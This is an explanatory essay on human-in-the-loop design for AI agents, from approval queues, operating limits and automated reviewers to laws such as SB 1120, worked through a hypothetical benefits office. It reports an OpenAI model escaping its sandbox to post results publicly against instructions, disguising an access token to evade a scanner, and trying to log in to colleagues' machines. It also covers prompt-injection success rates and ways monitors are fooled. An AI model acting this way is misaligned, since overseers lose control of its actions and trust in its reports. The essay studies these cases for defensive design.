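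California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI when they review requests for treatment, but the software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the patient's own history and the recommendation of the provider who requested the treatment.

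SB 1120 requires a person to make the decision, and specifies who that person must be and what they must look at. A benefits office that copied it would give decisions to stop someone's benefits to an officer trained in benefits law, rather than to whoever was free. The statute sets no level of accuracy at which the software could take over.

In September 2026, California also passed a law on AI-only firing decisions. Any rule about AI-only decisions raises the question, addressed in the SCHUFA judgment, of how much a manager must contribute before a decision no longer counts as AI-only.

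The best-known permanent exception concerns nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement makes human control depend on how reliable the technology is. Forty years without a false alarm would be little evidence of how a warning system would perform in a war.

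The earlier statement seems broader, because the word "informing" would cover a warning system whose alarm leaves a president only minutes to respond. The later one covers only the decision itself, although an earlier step may largely determine that decision, much as SCHUFA's score determined the bank's answer. Both are political commitments with no procedure for checking compliance.

### Exceptions in software

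Engineers can enforce an exception by writing it into the program that authorises actions. Taneja and Weber's tool gives each of its 33 action classes a severity rank, and the 13 classes with a rank of 75 or more are permanent exceptions. These include running code fetched from the internet and changing access rights.

A threshold has a practical advantage over a list because whoever adds a class has to rank it, and so cannot forget to decide whether it is an exception. But people choose the ranks, so a threshold of 75 is no more objective than a list.

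Taneja and Weber tested the tool on skills, which are packages of instructions that tell an agent how to do a job. They chose 54 skills that all of a public registry's scanners had cleared, but whose instructions contained an action from one of the thirteen classes. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had up to four turns to install each skill and confirm that it worked. It produced commands for 53 of them. For 23 of those (43%), it attempted an action that always needs approval, and the tool held or blocked every such action.

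Most of these attempts involved running code from the internet, which is how many ordinary programs are installed. The scanners checked for malicious skills, whereas the tool applies a rule about what an agent may do on an organisation's computers. A startup with two employees might allow an installer that a bank would forbid, even if both agreed it was harmless.

Although the tool succeeded 23 out of 23 times, Taneja and Weber calculate that its true success rate could be as low as 85%, and that the agent's true rate of attempts could be anywhere from 30% to 58%. They used one model and one prompt, in a fresh software container instead of a computer in everyday use, and they don't know whether the container made such attempts more or less common. An earlier run found attempts in only 4 of 54 skills, which they think was mainly because the agent couldn't execute commands and never reached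 the installation. They didn't test any competing tools.

Another limit is that the tool's own classification seems to determine which attempts counted, so the 23 would not include any action it wrongly treated as ordinary. The researchers checked 50 held actions by hand and found 49 in the right class, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

Jarmak calls the irreversible, wide-reaching actions that always need a person's approval a "permanent approval floor". A class of actions belongs there if wrongly handing over control would do more harm than the AI's record could justify. She uses no severity score, and the test requires a fresh judgement about each class.

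She stores her own policy in a persistent configuration so that each new session starts with the same limits. She also recommends giving the account that carries out an action only the permissions it needs, so that a mistaken approval can't do more damage than the approved operation.

Jarmak would test whether reviewers understand what they approve. Before they see the answer, they predict what the action will affect, explain how to reverse it, and find the evidence for the agent's claim. The benefits office could ask its reviewer which payments will end, when, and how to restart them. Jarmak presents her policy as an illustration and says it isn't evidence that the same classes would suit another system. She considers two of the seven pieces of evidence behind her chapter strong.

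In AWS's advice, how much oversight an action gets depends on how it is labelled. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk ones run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible ones need approval. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests a different baseline, with stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and external communications than for other changes.

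At the benefits office, the first scheme might let most letters go out automatically, because a follow-up letter can correct mistakes. Under the second scheme, all 50 letters a day are external communications and need strict approval. The office can adapt either scheme, but adopting one without working through its own list of actions would be unwise.

The second document also covers standing permissions, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and the agent may repeat it. AWS says each permission should cover one specific command, set of parameters or resource, and high-risk operations should either be ineligible or need renewed confirmation at set intervals. AWS advises against approving all future operations of a type without limits on their details, since that removes human oversight from all of them.

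In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines that would let each financial institution decide which uses of AI need stricter controls. The institution would rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it, then match its controls to the rating.

| Rule | Who drew the line | Test | What could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | EU legislators | Legal or similarly significant effect on a person | A contract, consent or an authorising law |
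| AI Act, two-person check | EU legislators | Remote biometric identification | A law that finds the check disproportionate, in some fields |
| SB 1120 | California's legislators | Denial, delay or change of care on medical grounds | A new statute |
| Nuclear statements | National governments | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | A change of policy |
| Taneja and Weber's tool | The supplier | Severity rank of 75 or more | A new rank or threshold |
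| Jarmak's approval floor | Whoever operates the agent | Harm greater than the record could justify | A change that limits the harm |
| AWS's tiers | The customer | Impact and reversibility, or type of operation | A new risk assessment |
| MAS's proposal | The bank | Impact, complexity and reliance | A new risk assessment |

A good record could contribute to a new risk assessment, so it may carry some weight under the last two. A bank that rated its own agents would have an incentive to give that record too much weight.

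### When only refusals need a person

An exception can require human review for one possible outcome and leave the other automatic. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for deciding which households receive humanitarian aid first when aid is scarce. The model may rank households and build a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". A person can veto its proposals, change the weights behind the ranking, and ask why a household is ranked where it is.

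Nowak justifies the rule by arguing that technology should change slowly where an error deprives somebody of aid. Existing methods give reason for caution, since a programme in Togo that ranked households from mobile-phone data excluded 53% of eligible ones as deployed. Nobody has yet trained AllotNet on real data, so the rule is not based on the model's own record.

At the benefits office, the same rule would let the agent pay emergency grants on its own but require it to send every refusal to the reviewer. On the earlier figures, a wrong payment loses £100 and a wrong refusal does £500 of harm. If the reviewer catches every error, a £5 review is worth the money when more than 5% of payments, or more than 1% of refusals, are wrong.

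If the agent proposed paying eight of the day's ten grants and refusing two, the reviewer's daily work on grants would fall from 50 minutes to ten. Eight families would get their money at once, and the other two would wait at the front of the reviewer's queue.

The rule needs a broad definition of refusal. If a family asks for £100 and the agent pays £40, the agent has refused £60. It can also refuse in effect by asking for more documents until the family gives up. SB 1120 covers both cases by listing delay and modification alongside denial. The office could require a person to review any payment below the amount requested and any request still open after a day.

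SB 1120 is less clear about approvals. Its prohibition covers only denying, delaying and modifying care, which suggests that software may approve treatment. But the law also reserves the determination of medical necessity to licensed professionals, and that could include decisions to approve care. A benefits office that wants to automate payments should say so explicitly in its own rule.

A mistaken grant can also do harm, because the family faces an unexpected debt if the office later demands the money back. A one-sided rule therefore suits small grants that the office never reclaims much better than a monthly benefit, where overpayments could build up to thousands of pounds. Fraudsters will also learn that grants are made without a check, so the office should allow each household only one automatic grant a month.

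A fixed budget creates a more serious problem. If the office has £600 left and ten families each ask for £100, an agent that ranks the families has in practice refused the last four, even if it never proposes a refusal. The ranking may not depend on need alone. Nowak's planner orders possible aid packages by how much need they meet per dollar, so a household in great need can rank low because helping it is expensive.

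The SCHUFA judgment supports the same conclusion, because a score that nearly always determines the outcome can itself count as the decision. When money is limited, the rule protects people only if someone reviews the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. A person should at least compare the families on either side of the cut-off before the money runs out.

### Actions in the wrong class

All these rules work only if a person or program recognises that an action is covered. Suppose the benefits office requires approval for every "benefit stop". The agent could set a household's monthly payment to £0 and call it a recalculation, or suspend the payment while it waits for a document. It could also correct an address to one outside the office's area, which makes the payment system end the claim overnight. In each case the household loses its income, but no "benefit stop" reaches the approval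 queue. This can happen even if the agent is not trying to avoid review, because each label looks reasonable.

Misclassification limits what even an excellent reviewer can do. If the software files a share *m* of benefit stops in a class that runs without approval, and wrong stops are as likely as correct ones to end up there, then:

share of wrong stops that go through = *m* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − catch rate)

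If 5% of stops are misfiled and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong stops they see, 24% of wrong stops go through, compared with 20% if none are misfiled. Even with a perfect reviewer, 5% would go through, because misfiled stops skip review. Misfiled stops may also be wrong more often than others, because an agent that has misunderstood a case is more likely to mislabel it.

Seeded errors in the queue won't reveal this, because they are already there. The office has to test the step before the queue. It could give the agent a dummy household and a reason to end its payments, then check whether the proposal arrives for approval under any of the names it might be given.

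The best safeguard is to classify an action by its effect. Before a change takes effect, a short program could calculate the household's next payment with and without it, counting any automatic steps that would follow. If the change would reduce the payment to zero, the action counts as a benefit stop, whatever the agent calls it. AWS similarly recommends using fixed rules rather than a language model for the final classification. Text in the untrusted documents behind a request could cause a model that reads them to mark the action low-risk.

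Taneja and Weber's tool also classifies the command itself, regardless of how a skill's instructions describe the action. If a command fits several classes, the tool applies the most severe. In one of their tests, the agent first tried to install a program in an ordinary way, and the tool held the command for routine review. When the agent tried again through another company's server, the tool classified the command as running remote code and blocked it, although both attempts carried out the same written instruction.

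Reading a skill's instructions in advance would often have given a reviewer the wrong idea of what the agent would do. In a separate test, Taneja and Weber recorded 144 commands that an agent ran while following skills. About 35% belonged to a class that appeared in none of the skill's own code examples. These all fell into the general class for ordinary commands, so the surprises in this sample were not severe, but a reviewer who had approved the plan would not have approved everything the agent did.

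Classification can also be too strict. Taneja and Weber checked 100 skills that their tool had flagged and judged 92 of the flags correct. In five of the other eight, a command downloaded data and passed it to a program that only formatted it, but the tool treated this as running downloaded code. Each mistake like this adds a needless approval to the queue.

Actions that fit no class need a rule too. An early version of Taneja and Weber's tool let some through. The current version puts them in the general class, which can earn release from approval. The benefits office would be safer sending any unfamiliar action to the reviewer until somebody has decided which class it belongs in. This should not take much of her time in an office with only five action classes.

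A rule that checks each action separately will miss some harm. An agent might cut a household's benefit by a tenth every month, and each cut might look like a small adjustment. The office would need a rule about the total change over several months as well as one about each decision. Taneja and Weber acknowledge a similar gap in their example of an agent that has far more access to private data than its job requires, although no single action looks excessive.

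Whole systems can also be misclassified. The AI Act lets a provider classify a system on the high-risk list as not high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. A provider could claim this exemption for the benefits agent by describing it as a drafting assistant. The Act partly limits this exemption by always treating a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

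At the end of each month, the office can look for misclassified cases by listing every household whose payments fell to zero without a person's approval. Some of these payments will have stopped for an innocent reason, such as a claim expiring on its planned date. The remaining households lost their payments without the approval that the exception was supposed to guarantee.

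## Choosing between a queue and other designs

Once the benefits office can recognise each kind of action, it has to choose how to control each one. An approval queue suits actions that can wait a while and that a reviewer can judge each on its own, as long as she doesn't get too many. For other actions, the office may do better to remove the agent's ability to take them, limit what the agent can do in a day, or give the claimant time to object.

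Ghanem arranges the choices into five levels. At the first, a person does the work. At the second, the machine advises and a person decides. At the third, called human-in-the-loop, the machine acts once a person has approved the particular action. At the fourth, the machine acts within preset limits, while a supervisor can step in and checks a sample afterwards. At the fifth, the machine acts alone. Ghanem thinks that most disputes about human oversight are really about whether people should approve each action or set the limits, and that the answer differs from one action to the next.

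The scale comes from a conceptual paper on software security, which reports no experiment and leaves each organisation to decide what counts as a serious consequence. Its criteria still apply fairly well to a benefits office. Together with the household's claim to a human decision, they lead to six questions, which the office should ask in order for each action class because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

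### Should the system be able to do this at all?

Ghanem reserves some decisions for people no matter how good the machine is, including changing what the system is supposed to do, widening its limits, replacing a model, switching off a control and signing off an incident. A machine may draft such a change but not decide on it. At the benefits office, the agent doesn't need to raise the £100 limit on grants or edit the log that auditors read. If it can't do these things, nobody has to review its requests to do them.

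The office can remove an ability from the agent by keeping the credentials out of its reach, as with the password for the payment system. According to Ghanem, after the Replit agent erased live records, the company began automatically separating development data from live data, improved its rollback and added a planning-only mode.

A barrier can have a weakness, however, and a more persistent agent is more likely to find it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for very long periods. In an internal test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging tool, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for code. Its sandbox, a restricted environment, was supposed to block outside access. The model spent an hour finding a way around the block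 and then posted the results, whereas earlier models had given up. An office that relies on such a barrier should try to break it again whenever the model changes.

Staff may also restore an ability that was removed from the agent. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally has to ask before it acts outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of the company's own users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. So it makes sense to remove the abilities that the work doesn't need and control the ones it does need in some other way.

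### Can the action be undone, and by when?

Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion, because an error that somebody can undo does limited harm. How long the error stays reversible matters as much as whether it can be reversed at all. An error in a change to bank details has to be caught before the next payment, so a check a month later comes too late.

Delayed execution uses the time before the deadline. The software accepts the request, notifies the claimant through contact details that were on file before the request arrived, and waits five days before using the new account. If she objects, the software cancels the change. This is a human-on-the-loop design in which the claimant can intervene, and she is well suited to do so because she knows whether she asked for the change.

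Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of wrong bank changes, and 60% of the affected claimants see the message and object in time. If the two checks fail independently, 20% × 40%, or 8%, of wrong changes get past both. With five wrong proposals a year, that is one wrong change every two and a half years, compared with one a year with the reviewer alone. The real rate is probably higher, because a fraudster who has taken over the claimant's phone can both fool the reviewer and intercept the message.

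Because of the delay, some payments would go to the old account. If the office pays every four weeks and requests arrive evenly, those made on 5 of every 28 days would be too late for the next payment. That is about 18% of changes, or 180 a year. A payment to the old account is usually a nuisance, but it is serious for a claimant who can no longer use that account.

Silence is also weak evidence of consent, since the claimant may be in hospital or may never have received the message. A message sent to an old address could also reveal to a violent former partner that the claimant has moved, so it should never contain the new details, and the office should let claimants mark a contact as unsafe.

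### Is there time for a competent review?

Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to make it. If there is too little time, the action should be governed by preset limits rather than a queue, or the machine shouldn't take it at all.

Time is one of seven conditions that Ghanem sets for effective review, each with a sign that shows whether the organisation meets it:

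| Condition | What the office can check |
|---|---|
| The reviewer could do the task without the agent | Her catch rate on seeded errors when she works unaided |
| She has enough time | Usual review time against the time available, and the length of the queue |
| She has the evidence, its source, the agent's uncertainty and the limits that apply | Gaps in the records of past decisions |
| She forms a view before seeing the agent's | The share of decisions with a view on record beforehand |
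| She stays alert | Her catch rate over time, and her rejections against the agent's known error rate |
| She is independent of the team that runs the agent | Who she reports to |
| She can stop the system | How long a stop takes in a drill |

The office can fix most of these failures within the queue, for example by showing the reviewer better evidence or changing who she reports to. It often can't fix a lack of time, because the deadline is set outside the office. A family that asks for an emergency grant at six on a Friday evening will wait 63 hours if the reviewer starts work at nine on Monday. If the family asked on a Tuesday morning, it could easily wait for a five-minute review.

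For the Friday request, the office can use operating limits, which are technical bounds on the amount, rate or scope of what the agent may do without asking. Ghanem's version is an "action envelope" that an accountable person sets in advance. The machine acts immediately within the envelope, and somebody audits the results. Actions outside it go to a queue or aren't available. Ghanem expects the actions inside to be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. A grant doesn't quite meet this test, so the office is relying on the £100 cap.

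The agent also needs an automatic stop in case an error repeats. Suppose it pays eight grants on an average day. If requests arrive independently, a limit of 12 payments a day would stop the agent on about 16 working days a year. A limit of 15 seems better because it would stop the agent on only about two, though it would raise the maximum daily loss from £1,200 to £1,500. After the stop, further requests should go to a person on call instead of being refused.

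When a local employer closes, many requests will arrive at once, and a rigid limit would delay grants when families most need them. Somebody must be able to raise the limit the same day. Ghanem would record each increase under the name of the person who made it, which discourages people from raising limits casually and never lowering them again.

Operating limits don't catch wrong decisions that fall within them. Two fraudulent grants a day would probably never trigger the stop, and they would cost £50,000 over a working year. The office has to look for them in some other way.

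### Can a reviewer see the error in a single item?

Sometimes a reviewer has the evidence in front of her but overlooks it because she has seen the agent's answer. The remedy is to use the AI as an adviser. She reads the evidence and records her decision before the software shows her what the agent would have done. If the two differ, she looks again or asks a colleague. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people form a judgement first reduced their reliance on the AI.

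Ghanem still treats it as a hypothesis that this also helps reviewers catch more of the agent's mistakes. The design can also weaken over time if busy reviewers type anything to unlock the agent's answer and then copy it. The office can detect this by counting how often a reviewer changes her recorded decision to match the agent's. If she nearly always does, her first decision adds nothing.

When one person is likely to miss something, the office can require two people to approve. The second should not see the first one's decision, because she may just agree with it. Even then, having a second reviewer can make the first less careful. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) considered how an organisation might assign two official overseers to an AI hiring system, and saw a risk that neither would feel responsible. If each reviewer catches 80% of errors alone but only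 55% when she knows somebody else is checking, the pair misses 45% × 45%, or about 20%. The office would then be paying two reviewers to catch about as many errors as one would catch alone.

Two-person approval also doesn't help when the error isn't in the item under review. Suppose the agent misreads a house number when it corrects an address. A week later, it sends a letter there asking for proof of income, and after 28 days without a reply it proposes stopping the benefit. The reviewer sees that the office sent a letter and that nobody answered. Both facts are true, and nothing in the proposal shows that the address is wrong.

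OpenAI saw a more deliberate version of this problem with its long-running model. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password, in what it was about to run. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

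OpenAI paused the model's internal use. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run instead of judging each action alone. If the model seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false.

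Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was low severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other machines its user controlled and tried to log in to other employees' machines, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on a machine, but the command timed out. A benefits office might consider these failures more serious if the machines held claimants' records.

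By July 2026, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It published no catch rate or false alarm rate, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behavior. The company also relied partly on the monitor itself to detect circumvention. The account is therefore more useful as an example of how to restore a system in stages than as evidence of how well such monitoring works.

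The office could begin with something much simpler, such as a program that flags any proposed stop if the household's contact details changed in the previous three months. That would have exposed the wrong house number. A fixed rule finds only the sequences that somebody thought of. A monitor built on a language model may detect others, but it will also raise some false alarms, and people may learn to fool it.

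### Can reviewers carry the volume?

If an action passes the earlier tests but there are too many for people to read properly, the office can let the agent act and audit a random sample afterwards. Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, such an audit of a system with good limits will catch more errors than approval of every action. This is another untested hypothesis, and the arithmetic makes it quite demanding. An audit finds:

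share of errors found = share of actions sampled × auditor's catch rate

If the office audits ten of its 50 letters a day, and an auditor who spends ten minutes on each catches 90% of the errors, the audit finds 18% of the wrong letters. A reviewer who reads all 50 finds more unless her catch rate has fallen below 18%. Anthropic's testers fell below that rate, but the office should measure its own reviewer's catch rate before assuming hers is as low. She also stops the wrong letters she catches before they go out, which an auditor checking sent letters can't do.

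Audits are much better at finding repeated faults than one-off mistakes. If a bad template spoils ten of the day's 50 letters, a random sample of ten has a 92% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 20% if only one letter is wrong. The office can then correct the template and write to everyone who received a spoiled letter. Sampled audits therefore suit classes of decisions in which errors tend to share a cause and the office can repair them late, provided somebody has the authority to act on the findings.

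#### An automated reviewer

Another way to handle a high volume of decisions is to have software review them. Auto-review, which OpenAI released for Codex in April 2026, is a second agent that decides whether the main agent may act outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues keep the two agents separate because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which gives it a reason to treat approval as an obstacle.

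According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewing agent receives a shortened record of the session and the exact action that needs approval. The record usually includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands and their results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewing agent can look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It then approves or refuses the action and gives its reasons. After a refusal, the main agent must find a safer way or ask the user, and it may not use a workaround to get the same result. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, stop the main agent's current turn.

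Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews them. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the main agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. It would have stopped 720 times with manual approval.

OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests, but it measured this on requests that users had approved. The figure therefore shows how rarely Auto-review blocks actions users want, and is little evidence of safety. OpenAI tested safety mostly on artificial cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. It also refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions for the agent in a file or web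 page. That result covers three kinds of attack, and the rate falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious. A benefits office would want to judge that for itself, since a false change to a claimant's record is one of the things it most needs to prevent.

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, commissioned a test that gave a less flattering result. Of 720 prompt injection attempts, 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model running with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access. None succeeded against three Anthropic models running with Anthropic's own automated reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so the comparison may be out of date, but it suggests that the reviewer helped and that some attacks still got through.

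Anthropic's reviewer works from less information. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the commands. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a document the agent reads never reach the reviewer. But the reviewer also can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

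This reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. At the benefits office, a reviewer could make a similar mistake if a claimant asked for one payment to go to her sister's account and the agent proposed a permanent change. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic reported.

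Anthropic considers 17% a big improvement for people who had switched off approval, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully. The choice therefore depends on how good the current reviewer is, which most organisations haven't measured.

OpenAI's documentation describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Actions stop at the same boundary as before, but a different reviewer checks them, and the agent gains no new access to files or the network. By contrast, the user who allowed every "python" command granted a permission, so those commands no longer stopped for review. If a user disagrees with a refusal from Auto-review, she can approve that exact action for one more attempt, but Auto-review still checks the attempt and can refuse again.

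The distinction matters when an office loosens review. If it replaces the person who approves bank changes with a second AI system, every change is still checked, and the office can go back to a person without redesigning anything. But the changes take effect without a person's approval, so the arrangement is no longer human-in-the-loop and can't satisfy a permanent exception. OpenAI also warns that people have misled Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox, and an agent that hides its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

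### Does the affected person have a claim to a human decision?

Where the law or the office's own policy entitles a household to a human decision, the AI should only advise, however accurate it is. An officer decides from the evidence and explains why.

For less serious decisions, an appeal may be enough. The agent decides, the office gives its reasons, and the claimant can ask a person to look again. That person should not be the one who audited the original decision, and must have the power to change it. If payments continue during the appeal, the appeal also works as an undo period.

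An appeals process corrects errors only for people who appeal. Suppose one in five wrongly treated households appeals, and the officer corrects 90% of those cases. The office then corrects only 18% of its errors. Some households may not appeal because they can't read the letter or are afraid of the office. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the agent makes few mistakes, though each successful appeal should count as an error in the agent's record.

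### Using several designs together

Most action classes need more than one of these designs, because each one misses something. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects or stops individual outputs, as when a radiologist changes an AI system's report on one patient. In the systemic layer, people look at many cases together and change the system or how staff use it. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties.

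Some faults are visible only from the second layer. If the benefits agent asks claimants with foreign names for extra documents slightly more often than others, each request may look reasonable on its own, so somebody has to compare the groups over several months. A reviewer who corrects the same telephone number in many letters also needs a way to reach whoever can change the template, so that the error doesn't keep recurring.

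One person can work in several layers, which is likely in a small office, but each task should be assigned to a named person. Gaube and colleagues developed their scheme at a research seminar and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The scheme helped reveal gaps in responsibility, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm.

Anthropic's Claude Code team combines many of these designs when it changes its own software. *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, an article on the Japanese trade site @IT, describes the process. Automated tests and AI reviewers check every change, and a classifier then rates its risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval, medium-risk changes need one and high-risk changes need two. Changes to some parts of the code always need human review. Employees usually try new features before the team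 releases them to customers in stages, and the team can quickly switch off or reverse a bad change.

The team also watches how many changes it has to reverse and how many incidents occur. If these rise, it has only moved human work from review to repair. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reversed fell by over 40%. The lower share is encouraging, but an exact doubling in changes and an exact 40% fall in the share reversed would still mean a fifth more reversals. The team can also reverse a change only if somebody notices the fault, and a software change is far easier to undo than the loss of a home.

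Anthropic now sells a version of this process. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that the company advises most customers to start the service in observe-only mode before they require its approval. The benefits office could do the same with any automated reviewer, and compare its answers with those of a person who hasn't seen them.

### A design for each of the office's five classes

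For the benefits office, the six questions lead to these designs:

| Action class | Design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a claimant | After promotion, the agent sends letters within daily limits, and the office audits ten a day. Letters that might disclose an address stay in the queue. | A second letter corrects most mistakes, and 50 a day are a lot to read carefully. |
| Address correction | The agent makes the change and sends a confirmation to a safe contact. The office audits three a day and flags any benefit stop that follows. | The office can normally reverse it, and the worst harm comes from later steps. |
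| Emergency grant of up to £100 | The agent pays within operating limits. A person decides on refusals and part payments, and audits two payments a day. | A hungry family can't wait, and the loss from a wrong payment is small. |
| Change of bank account | A reviewer approves each change after telephoning the claimant on an old number. A five-day undo period follows. | The money may be gone after the next payment, and four a day are easy to review. |
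| Stop of a household's benefit | An officer decides from the evidence before seeing the agent's proposal. The household can appeal to somebody else. | The office can't undo an eviction, and the household has a claim to a human decision. |

The office has never set a tolerable failure rate for address corrections, and it should do so before it releases them from approval.

If each audited letter takes the reviewer ten minutes, each bank change 20, each benefit stop 30 and every other item five, her daily total is 245 minutes instead of 400. This leaves out alerts, appeals and the letters that stay in the queue. Because she no longer reads every letter, she can spend 110 of those minutes on bank changes and benefit stops, the decisions that can do the most harm, compared with 25 when she reviewed everything.

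At £1 a minute, spending half an hour reviewing each benefit stop costs £7,500 a year. If the officer catches 80% of the agent's errors and a wrongful stop does £50,000 of harm, the review pays for itself as long as the agent gets more than about one stop in 1,300 wrong. If the agent makes fewer errors than that, the office would be spending part of the money to honour the household's claim to a human decision, and it should be open about that.

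The table doesn't settle every case. Suppose a payment run starts at midnight, and at eleven the agent finds signs that a fraudster got a family's bank details changed the week before. Nobody will be at work until nine. If the payment goes out, the office may never recover the money. If the agent holds it back, the family may wake up without its income, and the office's rules treat cutting a payment to zero as stopping a benefit, which only a person can do. The lack of time is a reason to let the agent act within limits, but the family's claim to the money is a reason to wait for a person.

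If the payment is worth £800 and a night's delay does £20 of harm to a genuine claimant, costs alone would favour holding it whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 40. But an agent that followed this rule could delay payments to 40 families with genuine claims to stop one fraud.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent hold a single payment until ten in the morning, but not stop the benefit. The reviewer looks at held payments first when she arrives. Ghanem allows something similar in computer security, where a machine may block a suspicious source if the block expires automatically. The office could permit three holds a night and have the software telephone a duty manager before placing any more, since a fault that froze the whole payment run would be worse than the fraud.

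The office also has to decide what happens if nobody has reviewed the case by ten. Paying the old account is the safer default for most claimants because it keeps the money from going to a stranger, but it is the wrong default for a claimant whose violent former partner controls that account. No preset rule is safe for her, so if she has told the office about him, her record should send the case to the duty manager that night.
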